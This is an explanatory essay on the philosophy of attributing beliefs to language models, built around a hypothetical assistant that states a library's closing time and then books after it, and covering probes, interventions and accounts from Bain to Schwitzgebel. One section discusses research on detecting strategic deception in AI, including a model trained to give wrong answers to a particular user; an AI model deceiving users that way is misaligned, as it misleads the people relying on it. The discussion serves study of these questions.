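# The Use Criterion for Attributing Beliefs to Language Models

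## What it means for a language model to state a fact and fail to act on it

Under the use criterion, a state of a person or machine counts as a particular belief only if it guides inferences and actions the way that belief should. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. Philosophers and computer scientists now apply it to language models because these models sometimes state a fact correctly and then plan or act as though it were false.

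In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant that runs on a language model when the town library closes on Fridays, and the assistant correctly answers five o'clock. Later in the conversation, the user asks it to book a time on Friday to collect a reserved book from the desk. The assistant books six o'clock, although the library will be closed by then and nothing in the conversation suggested that the desk stays open later.

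The assistant said that the library closes at five on Fridays but did not use this fact when it made a booking. It may not believe the fact, and may only have produced a correct string of words. It may believe it in part, because its state fits the pattern of believing when it answers questions but not when it makes plans. Or it may believe it but have failed in some other way, for example by not recalling the closing time and checking the booking against it.

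*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) reports cases of this kind from an experiment in which a language model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text characters. In three decisions that the paper highlights, the model moved towards a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same maze. The researchers asked the question in a separate run, however, so the model may not have worked out the answer when it chose the move. That explanation fits the library example less well, since the assistant's answer appears a few lines above the booking.

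### The vocabulary of belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006). This is broader than the everyday use, in which "I believe so" often signals doubt. Most beliefs in the philosophical sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and a person can have them without thinking about them.

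A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Philosophers use P to stand for any proposition, and in the library example P is that the library closes at five on Fridays. People can take other attitudes to the same P. A student with an essay due may fear that the library closes at five, while a librarian with a train to catch may hope that it does.

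Beliefs ought to match the world and desires need not, a difference usually called direction of fit. Wanting something that isn't the case is not a mistake in the way that believing it is. Action takes both a belief and a desire. Someone who believes that doing A will bring about E, who wants E and has no stronger desire against it, will typically form the intention to do A. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show what someone believes. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. A human clerk who knew the closing time could still book six o'clock out of spite. The library example is puzzling partly because nothing suggests that the assistant has a desire of that sort.

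A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). We can interpret the number through bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. For someone whose credence that it is open is c, the ticket is worth on average c × $1 + (1 − c) × $0, or c dollars. A person who thinks "open" three times as likely as "closed" has a credence of 0.75 and should pay no more than 75 cents. But a higher credence doesn't always go with plain belief. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open, while she believes outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. Likewise, the assistant could have said "five" without qualification while having a low credence in it. That would hardly explain the booking, since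 four o'clock is safe whether the library closes at five or at seven.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that tends to shatter when struck. It has this disposition even if nobody ever strikes it. A belief comes with many dispositions. A person who believes that P tends to agree when someone says that P, to be surprised if P turns out false, to accept Q once she sees that P implies Q, and to rely on P when she carries out her plans. Philosophers disagree about whether these tendencies make up the belief or are only outward signs of it. On either view, agreeing that P is only one of them. The library assistant gave the right answer but, on this occasion at least, did not rely on it.

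### Saying and believing in people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* defines asserting that P as claiming that P is the case. Asserting a proposition is one of several things a speaker can do with it. She can also ask whether the library closes at five, or say "if the library closes at five, we should hurry", without claiming that it does.

People usually believe what they assert, but liars don't, and people can also hold beliefs they don't assert. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong, for example, had good reason to keep quiet. In both cases, the person has a motive that explains the gap between what they say and what they believe.

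Other human cases are closer to the library example because the speaker appears sincere. People with Capgras delusion insist that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a relative or close friend, yet they may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the person who is supposedly missing. Philosophers disagree about these patients in much the same way that one could disagree about the assistant. Some hold that the delusion is not a belief because it does not function as one, some hold that it is a belief, and others place it in between. Implicit bias raises a similar dispute. A person may sincerely say that race makes no difference to her and still react more coldly when she works with a Black partner. Psychologists and philosophers have not settled whether the reaction reveals a belief or only an association she picked up from her culture.

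### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, transforms these lists through many steps called layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time.

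The transformations depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust through training. In pre-training, they give the model the start of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later training shapes how the model responds to people. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly.

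Neither stage aims to produce beliefs. Some sceptics, including the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, have argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and in the process people came to track the truth about many things. Predicting text well might likewise require some internal record of what is true. The reply does not establish that any model has such a record, but it does mean that finding out requires examining the model.

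A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. What changes between conversations is the text in its context window, which is the text the model can take into account at a given moment. The library assistant may have the closing time in its weights, if the library's website was among the training text, or in its context window, if it has just looked the page up.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) defines an instance as a model together with a particular text in its context window. Smolin and Wilder found that instances of the same model can differ in what they report. They had two models each reason about the same case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A question about what "the model"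 believes may therefore need to specify an instance. In the library example, the instance that makes the booking already has the correct closing time in its text.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is ordinary text that affects everything the model writes after it, but it may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In a typical decision, the model's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning.

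An agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a command, such as a request to a library's booking system. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that language models showed too little behaviour to infer beliefs from, because the models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That objection no longer applies to agents, because an observer can compare a booking with what the model said about the library's opening hours. Another of their worries still applies. Researchers often measure a person's credences by paying her for good bets or forecasts, and it is unclear that a language model would care about the money.

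Researchers can also examine the inside of a model far more closely than that of a person. A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a small separate model trained to read information off those activations, much as one might try to tell from a brain scan whether someone thinks a claim is true. Okcu and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before their model began to reason. When tested on maze states that were not in their training data, the probes correctly identified whether the model was carrying the key every time, but found its exact position only about a third of the time.

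A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses that information when it acts. Researchers test this with interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's activations, weights or reasoning text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. In their example, researchers change the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that they mark it as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using those activations as a belief.

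### What depends on the answer

People ask an assistant for facts to learn about the world, but they also use its answers to predict what it will do. If an assistant says a venue closes at five, the user expects it to book a time before five and may not check the booking. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) warns that a probability a model reports on request may have no connection to any decision the model makes. In its example, a medical agent fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating the questions as a burden on the patient, and the two faults need different fixes. The agent's reported confidence helps a developer tell which fault it has only if the same confidence governs what the agent does.

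Reports serve this purpose better for some models than for others. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict models' decisions about screening patients for kidney disease, whom to suspect in the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive success they got from using all of a model's other answers. For weak models, it gave considerably less. The result is encouraging for strong models, but it covers only one-off decisions in reply to a prompt, not long tasks in which an agent uses tools.

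Accusations of lying also depend on belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he thinks is untrue. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. An assistant that gave the wrong closing time because it had read an outdated page would be mistaken but would not be lying.

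Research on detecting deception in AI systems also depends on attributing beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and they argue that sorting the examples requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Such claims are hard to support, and for current models there may be no fact that settles them. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a response to the name, without any aim of misleading her. A prompt that sets a fictional scene can lead a model to play a part, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie can be honest in context.

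The library assistant's first answer was true, but it may still have been a lie, depending on whether the assistant believed it. If the assistant believed that the library closes at five and failed to apply that belief, the answer was sincere. If it had no belief either way about the closing time, the answer was not a lie under the traditional definition, which requires a liar to believe that her statement is false. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg's 1973 definition requires only that the speaker not believe the statement. Under that definition, the assistant lied if it had no belief about the closing time and intended the user to accept its answer.

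## Philosophical accounts on which belief guides inference and action

Whether the library assistant lied depends on whether it believed its own answer, which depends on what counts as belief. Most philosophical accounts connect belief with inference and action, though in different ways.

### From Bain to Braithwaite

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued in 1859 that to believe something is to be ready to act on it. On this view, a traveller who calls a bridge safe but refuses to step onto it does not believe that it is safe. Charles Sanders Peirce, a founder of pragmatism, took up the idea in 1878. He thought that a belief establishes a habit of action, so two people whose beliefs would lead them to act alike in every situation hold the same belief, even if it feels different to each of them. Peirce compared this difference in feeling to playing one tune in two keys.

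In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure credence by readiness to act. Suppose a walker at a crossroads thinks, without being sure, that the left-hand road leads to her village, and she can see a man across the fields who would know. The more confident she is, the shorter the detour she will make to ask him. Let p be her credence that the left-hand road is correct, r the value to her of taking the correct road, w the value of taking the wrong one, and c the value she would lose by making the longest detour she would accept. If she takes the left-hand road without asking, the expected value is p × r + (1 − p) × w. If she makes that longest detour, she is sure to take the correct road but loses c, so the value is r − c. These two amounts are equal, so p = 1 − c/(r − w). If taking the correct road rather than the wrong one is worth $20 to her, and the longest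 detour she would accept is $5 worth of trouble, her credence is 0.75.

The calculation depends on how much the walker cares about getting home as well as how far she would walk. In his full theory, Ramsey therefore infers a person's credences and the strengths of her desires together, from her choices among many options.

In the early 1930s, Richard Braithwaite, who edited Ramsey's papers after Ramsey's death, defined plain belief in P as having P in mind and being disposed to act as if P were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus, who defended a similar view in 1990, also treated the disposition to act as part of the belief itself.

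### Chisholm's objection and Stalnaker's formula

This definition runs into trouble because what someone does also depends on her desires and other beliefs, as in the umbrella example. Roderick Chisholm made this objection in 1957. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) retells one of Chisholm's examples, in which Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He will set off for the station only if he wants to collect her and knows roughly how to get there.

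The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for anyone who defines belief purely by outward behaviour. If the definition names particular actions, it will be wrong about people with unusual desires. If it adds a condition about what the person wants, it relies on the kind of mental state it was supposed to explain away.

In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker explains belief and desire in terms of each other. As Stanley quotes him in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, a person believes P if she is disposed to do things that would probably get her what she wants, supposing that P and the rest of her beliefs were true. She desires P if she is disposed to do things that would probably make P true, supposing that her beliefs were true.

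To apply the formula to the library example, suppose the assistant wants the user to get the book. A six o'clock booking would achieve that if the library closed at seven, but not if it closed at five, so the booking counts against the assistant believing that the library closes at five. Its earlier answer, "five", counts in favour of that belief, because if the assistant wants to tell the user the truth, the answer satisfies that desire only if the library closes at five.

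The result depends on what the assistant wants. If it only wanted to complete the booking form, six o'clock would do as well as four, and the booking would not be evidence of what it believed. The formula also concerns what a system tends to do, so one booking is not enough evidence. An observer would need to know whether the assistant generally avoids booking after closing time when it has access to the hours.

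Besides suitable action, Stalnaker's account includes a condition about where beliefs come from, modeled on the way a tree's rings indicate its age. Someone believes P only if she is in a state that, under ideal conditions, she would be in only if P were true, and because P was true. This ties the belief to a particular fact. The assistant's state would be about the library's closing time because, under ideal conditions, the actual closing time determines what the assistant reads on the library's website. A belief can be false when conditions are not ideal, such as when the page is outdated.

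Stalnaker identifies what a person believes with a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be. On this view, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express one belief. Stanley points out that there would then be only one mathematical truth, which everybody knows. People would also believe everything that follows from what they believe, which Stanley finds plainly contrary to common sense. For example, in every world where the library is shut from five onwards on Fridays, it is shut at six on Fridays. An assistant that believed it was shut from five would therefore already believe it was shut at six, with no step of reasoning at which it could go wrong. Without further assumptions, this view rules out the natural explanation of a mismatch, which is that the assistant knew the closing time but failed to work out that six was too late.

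### Lewis and functionalism

Stalnaker's formula contains "desires" and "beliefs", so it cannot explain belief to someone who understands neither. David Lewis had offered a way around this problem in 1972, using a technique that Ramsey devised for scientific theories. Lewis imagines a detective who explains a murder by describing what three people, X, Y and Z, did to the victim and to one another. The detective doesn't say who they are, but if only one trio fits the story, X is whoever plays X's part in it.

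We can do the same for the mind, starting with ordinary claims about how mental states work. Looking at a sign with the Friday hours typically causes a visitor to believe that the library closes at five. An essay deadline typically causes her to want a book. This belief and desire together typically cause an intention to go before five, which typically causes her to walk through the door before five. Lewis's technique is to replace the mental words with letters. There are states x, y and z such that looking at the sign typically causes x, the deadline typically causes y, x and y together typically cause z, and z typically causes her to walk through the door before five.

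Let T stand for the whole set of claims, S for what reaches the senses and A for actions. Then T(belief, desire, intention; S, A) becomes ∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z; S, A), where "∃x" means "there is some x". The belief is whichever state fills the place of x. The definition contains no mental words, so it is not circular. A full version would include everything people commonly know about the mind and would define all mental states at once.

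This is the main reply to Chisholm. On this view, no behaviour follows from a single belief, so beliefs cannot be defined one at a time. The drawback is that behaviour tests only combinations of states. The six o'clock booking shows that the model lacks at least one of four things, but not whether it lacks the belief that the library closes at five, the desire to get the user the book, the belief that the desk closes with the library, or competent planning.

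Lewis's definition is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel, magnetic or optical, as long as it stores and returns data for a computer. A belief's role includes both its causes and its effects. Someone who believes Q and "if Q then P" typically comes to believe P when she thinks about them, and someone who looks at a red shirt in good light typically comes to believe that it is red. These beliefs then typically lead to suitable intentions and, when she is willing to be open, to assertions.

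For a functionalist, a state is a belief partly because of how it is used and partly because of what causes it. The word "typically" allows for exceptions. In a 1980 paper on pain, Lewis went further and imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics instead of groaning. Lewis argued that the man is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally. By the same reasoning, a state that doesn't guide inference or action in one individual could still be a belief if it plays the role of belief in others of the same kind. To apply this to the library assistant, we would have to decide whether its "kind" is this one instance, all instances of the model, or language models in general.

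### Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism

Dispositionalists define belief by its effects alone. The modern version descends from Gilbert Ryle, whose 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* discusses a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells herself and others that the ice is thin. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and draws conclusions from this belief.

Eric Schwitzgebel has developed this into the best-known current account. He defines believing P as fitting, closely enough and in the right respects, the set of dispositions that people associate with believing P. He uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge, which involves three kinds of disposition. Behavioural dispositions include going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Phenomenal dispositions concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to find the beer gone. Cognitive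 dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example by concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, so the assistant could say "the library closes at five" without believing it, or could believe it despite making one bad booking.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone who enjoys parties, likes meeting strangers and takes the lead in conversation is an extravert, and nothing further is needed to make her one. Similarly, someone with enough of the right dispositions believes that there is beer in the fridge, whatever is going on in her brain. On this view, use constitutes belief, provided that "use" covers private reactions and conclusions as well as outward behaviour, so some people who cannot act can still have beliefs. A language model without conscious experience would be a borderline believer at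 best, but it could fully have what Schwitzgebel calls "belief*".

Schwitzgebel's answer to Chisholm differs from Lewis's. In 2002 he aimed to say when a person has a particular belief, not to rid psychology of mental words, so he could freely mention the person's desires and other beliefs. In a later paper, *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he adds that Lewis's technique could ideally remove all the terms for cognitive states at once, leaving only references to behaviour and conscious experience.

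The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a guest, because he is stingy or because a gunman has told him to keep quiet. These excuses don't count against his having the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could list all the possible excuses, but he suggests a rough test. A lapse is easier to excuse if it is confined to a narrow set of circumstances and the rest of the pattern is intact. If Joe denies having beer and is neither lying nor confused about the question, the lapse is harder to excuse, because he will probably fail to act on the belief elsewhere too. Schwitzgebel treats distraction and faulty reasoning as partial excuses, and they are two of the most likely explanations for the assistant's booking.

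### Interpretationism in Davidson and Dennett

Interpretationists also look to patterns of behaviour, but they ask whether an outside observer could make sense of those patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Daniel Dennett's version with three ways of making predictions. We can use physics to predict the path of a diver falling towards the water, and knowledge of what hearts are for to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. But neither method is much help in predicting that Heddy will board up her windows, telephone her relatives and stock up on tinned food. An observer who supposes that Heddy believes a hurricane is coming, and wants to survive it, can see what these actions have in common. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance, and he thinks that any system whose behaviour it predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".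 He accepts that a good enough chess computer would qualify.

Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what she believes at the same time, because each is evidence about the other. On his account, something has beliefs if an interpreter could in principle succeed at this. In the library example, an interpreter might suppose that by "closes" the assistant means the time when staff stop admitting new readers, while the desk stays open until seven. That would make both the answer and the booking reasonable, but nothing in the conversation supports it, and the assistant's use of "closes" elsewhere would probably rule it out. Davidson and Dennett both accept that two interpretations may sometimes fit all the behaviour equally well, and that there is then no fact about which one is correct.

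For interpretationists, a system uses P when its behaviour makes sense if it believes P and has suitable desires. Versions of interpretationism differ on whether this behaviour constitutes the belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) draws on a distinction by the philosopher William Child. On the stronger view, believing P consists in being interpretable as believing P. On the weaker view, the two always go together, but neither need consist in the other, so interpretable behaviour is still perfectly reliable evidence of belief.

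Dennett adds the condition that a system counts as a believer only when attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a device. This excludes a thermometer. An observer could say that it believes the room is at twenty degrees and wants to report this, but anyone who knows how a thermometer works can already predict everything it does, so attributing beliefs to it explains nothing more.

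### Representationalism and the belief box

Representationalists think that someone who believes P must have something in her mind that stands for P. Most philosophers of mind accept some form of this view. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", much as a spreadsheet stores "the value in cell A1 is 4" in machine code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the believer must also be able to call up the representation as a premise when it bears on a question and when she is working out how to get what she wants.

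People often describe this by saying that a sentence meaning P is in someone's "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) say in *Against dispositionalism* that this metaphor misleads people into thinking that all beliefs are stored in one place. The boxes were meant to show that the same representation can serve in different attitudes. A sentence meaning "the library closes at five" is in the belief box of someone who plans around the closing time, and in the desire box of someone who hopes it closes then so they can go home. The metaphor doesn't require any claim about where in the mind the sentences are.

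For representationalists, being available for use in inference and action is part of what makes a representation a belief. Each inference or action is an effect of the belief and evidence that the system has it. Representationalists disagree with Schwitzgebel because they hold that a system does not believe P unless it contains a representation of P, however well it behaves.

The form of the representation also matters, because it affects how easily a believer could fail to use it. Some philosophers think that beliefs are more like maps than sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every town at once, whereas rewriting the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" leaves every other sentence unchanged until someone draws the consequences. If the assistant had something like a timetable with Friday evening blacked out, the representation would already include the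 clash with six o'clock. If it had only a sentence giving the closing time, it would have to infer that six was too late, and it could fail to do so. Stalnaker's possible-worlds account rules out such a failure.

The library assistant's context window contains an English sentence giving the closing time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that stored sentences of this kind can be beliefs in Fodor's sense. They discuss programs that act as characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file of observations in English, which a language model uses to plan its day. These sentences are true or false, and they affect what the characters do. The library assistant, however, did not act on the sentence in its context window. If that sentence had no effect on planning, it would meet only the condition about content.

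### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to test whether behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and storing the list in a machine. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

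Such a machine would need far more entries than there are particles in the universe, but Block's argument only requires that the machine is conceivable. He was writing about intelligence, but the argument carries over to belief. The machine prints "five" when asked when the library closes, and prints a request for four o'clock when asked to make a booking. The answer and the booking agree only because the programmers made every entry consistent. If a programmer had mistyped the closing time in one entry, no other entry would change.

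A functionalist can therefore deny that the machine believes anything. It keeps track of the conversation so far, but it has no separate state that was caused by reading the library's hours, combines with a desire to produce an intention, and also causes the spoken answer. A representationalist can also deny that the machine has beliefs, because it stores sentences that mean "the library closes at five" only as lines to print and never uses one as a premise.

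Block's machine is a harder case for anyone who relies on behaviour alone. Schwitzgebel accepts that, on such a view, even a solid block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always behaved like a believer. His own account avoids this result by including conscious experience and reasoning. *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2023) uses them to exclude puppets, which have no experiences and draw no conclusions, and they would also exclude Block's machine. This reply works well for consciousness but less well for reasoning. The machine prints all the right conclusions, so denying that it draws them seems to require looking at how it produces its output, which a dispositionalist is supposed to be able to ignore.

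No language model could work entirely as Block's machine does, because there are far more possible conversations than a model has weights. But a model could have learned some responses separately, so that whatever makes it answer "five" to a question plays no part in how it makes bookings. No single state would then guide both the answer and the bookings.

### The dispute over inner architecture

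Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use experiments on people to argue against dispositionalism. In a 1956 study of card sorting, some participants had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others had to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts. The correct piles are identical, yet participants given the second instruction were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to the form of the participants' beliefs about their task. The second belief contains two negations, and someone holding a spade has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can apply it. A dispositionalist can include slow sorting among the dispositions that go with the second belief, but this does not explain why the sorting is slow.

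Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite similar evidence about inference. In a 2012 experiment, participants read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they responded more readily to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not have the same effect on their responses to a 3. The participants apparently drew the inference automatically, in the direction that the "if" allows. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind operates on representations with a sentence-like structure, and that this is why beliefs can serve as premises.

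They also make a more general argument about causes. Fragility alone never breaks a glass, since something has to hit it and some structure in the glass has to give way. Beliefs cause actions and other beliefs, so a dispositionalist must say what gives a belief its effects. If a mental representation does, they argue, then representations explain those effects and dispositionalism has nothing left to explain. If the dispositionalist instead says that beliefs have no effects, it is hard to see how one belief could lead to another.

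Schwitzgebel (2024) replies that people don't care about inner structure when they ask what someone believes. In *Two-Layer Metaphysics*, he describes an alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and works as a tax attorney. Rudolfo files his clients' returns by April 15, worries when returns are late and has all the experiences one would expect. The representationalist must say whether anyone needs to look inside Rudolfo to find out if he believes that taxes are due on April 15. If not, requiring a particular inner structure makes no difference to whether he has the belief. If so, his colleagues do not know whether he believes it, although they know everything about how he acts, thinks and feels. And if a scan showed the wrong structure, people would need a new word for what Rudolfo has in common with human attorneys. Schwitzgebel expects that they would soon use the new word wherever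 they now use "believe".

In *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief*, he also considers the opposite case, an alien called Breana who has a stored representation meaning that microbes live beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. But she pictures Europa as sterile, would deny that anything lives there, would not be surprised to learn that nothing does, and never uses the stored information when planning. It would be strange to insist that she believes that microbes live there. Most representationalists could agree, because they too require the representation to function as a belief.

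The two sides disagree about representations that someone uses only some of the time. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a person reads an email saying that a bridge will be out, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only when she sees the bridge. This closely parallels the case of the library assistant. Schwitzgebel regards the driver's belief as in-between while she is on the road. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that she believed all along that the bridge was out but failed to retrieve the belief in time. They think that testing what she could recall or recognise, and under what conditions, would distinguish a belief that is hard to retrieve from one she has lost.

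Schwitzgebel holds that the experiments show how belief works in human beings, not what belief is. On his view, dispositions make it true that someone believes P, and the underlying structure explains how she comes to have them. He reports that he and Mandelbaum have agreed in conversation that this partly reconciles their views. The distinction answers the card-sorting study, because a fact about how people represent their instructions can hardly show that Rudolfo has no beliefs. But it doesn't settle whether the word "belief" should apply to the dispositions or to the structure. The 2017 paper argues that if representations explain the central features of belief, such as its role in inference, then they are part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel answers a similar point from a reader by noting that classification doesn't always follow deep structure. People stopped calling whales fish, but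 they still use "fruit" in a way that botanists don't.

Schwitzgebel was less firm in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), where he wrote that if science ever found the one structure that people have when they believe that their daughter is at school, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." His later argument gives him no reason to, since a structure found in every human believer might still be missing in Rudolfo. He also doubts that science will find such a structure. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he asks which exact representation is supposed to cause a given action. If the assistant had booked four o'clock, the cause might have been a representation that the library closes at five, that it is shut by six, or that it is open all afternoon. A dispositionalist does not have to say which one it was.

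The table below sets out what each account requires before a system counts as believing P.

| Account | Inference | Action | Inner structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | The state typically results from beliefs that imply P and leads to beliefs that follow from P | With desires and other beliefs, the state typically causes suitable intentions and actions | Some state must fill the causal role, whatever its material |
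| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel's version) | A tendency to draw conclusions from P, other things being equal | A tendency to assert P and rely on it, other things being equal, with fitting conscious reactions | None in particular, so long as it supports the dispositions |
| Interpretationism | Conclusions that make sense if the system believes P | Behaviour that an observer can best predict or understand by attributing the belief | None in particular |
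| Representationalism | A representation of P that is available as a premise | The same representation is available for planning how to satisfy desires | A representation of P, which Fodor takes to be sentence-like |

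## How the use criterion has been stated for language models

Philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind, so anyone applying one to a language model has to decide what to look for. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation inside the model that guides its output, while Schwitzgebel looks for a pattern in what the model writes.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements

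Suppose a probe can read a pattern in a model's activations that seems to mark sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each a matter of degree, for treating such a pattern as belief-like.

Accuracy requires the pattern to mark mostly true sentences as true, on questions that a well-trained model ought to get right. Coherence requires the pattern to mark sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change how it is marked. Uniformity requires the same pattern to work across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities. Use requires the model to employ the pattern "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output.

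Accuracy is too weak by itself because researchers can test it only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Among such sentences, the true ones usually share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is close to guessing, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

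A probe can also be accurate about something the model ignores. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe could in principle have learned the rules during its own training, recovered the list of moves from the activations, and worked out the board itself. The model would then have no representation of the board.

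Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent pattern should mark exactly one of the two answers as true. However, many things besides belief are coherent. A pattern that marked what is true in a certain novel would pass the test, and one that marked what most Westerners believe would roughly pass it too.

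Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. If a model marked truth differently for every subject, researchers could not read its beliefs on questions they had not already studied. There is some evidence that models are not fully uniform. One 2023 study found that the pattern separating true from false sentences about cities differed between affirmative and negative ones. Uniformity alone would not establish belief, because a model could also record what most people say in the same way for every subject.

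A pattern could meet all three of these requirements and still have no effect on what the model does. The use criterion also requires such an effect, which the umbrella example illustrates. In that example, a user who does not want to get wet has a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. After researchers make the model mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, on the grounds that a newspaper gives at least some temporary protection.

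The new answer is bad advice, but it makes sense for an adviser who wants the user to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas don't work. If the model had recommended the apple, the change might simply have damaged the model. In another example, too, only the model's belief changes and its goal stays the same. A user wants the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. After researchers make the model mark "75 is bigger than 50" as false, it recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

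Both examples are imaginary, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that use is hard to test in practice. Testing whether a model uses a representation of grammar is fairly easy. After "People", a model should predict "are", and if researchers change its representation of the noun from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Beliefs have no such fixed effect on text, since a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive will both do better with true beliefs but will write different things. Nobody knows what a given model aims to do, if anything, or what overall procedure turns its beliefs into text, so researchers often cannot say in advance how changing a belief should change the output.

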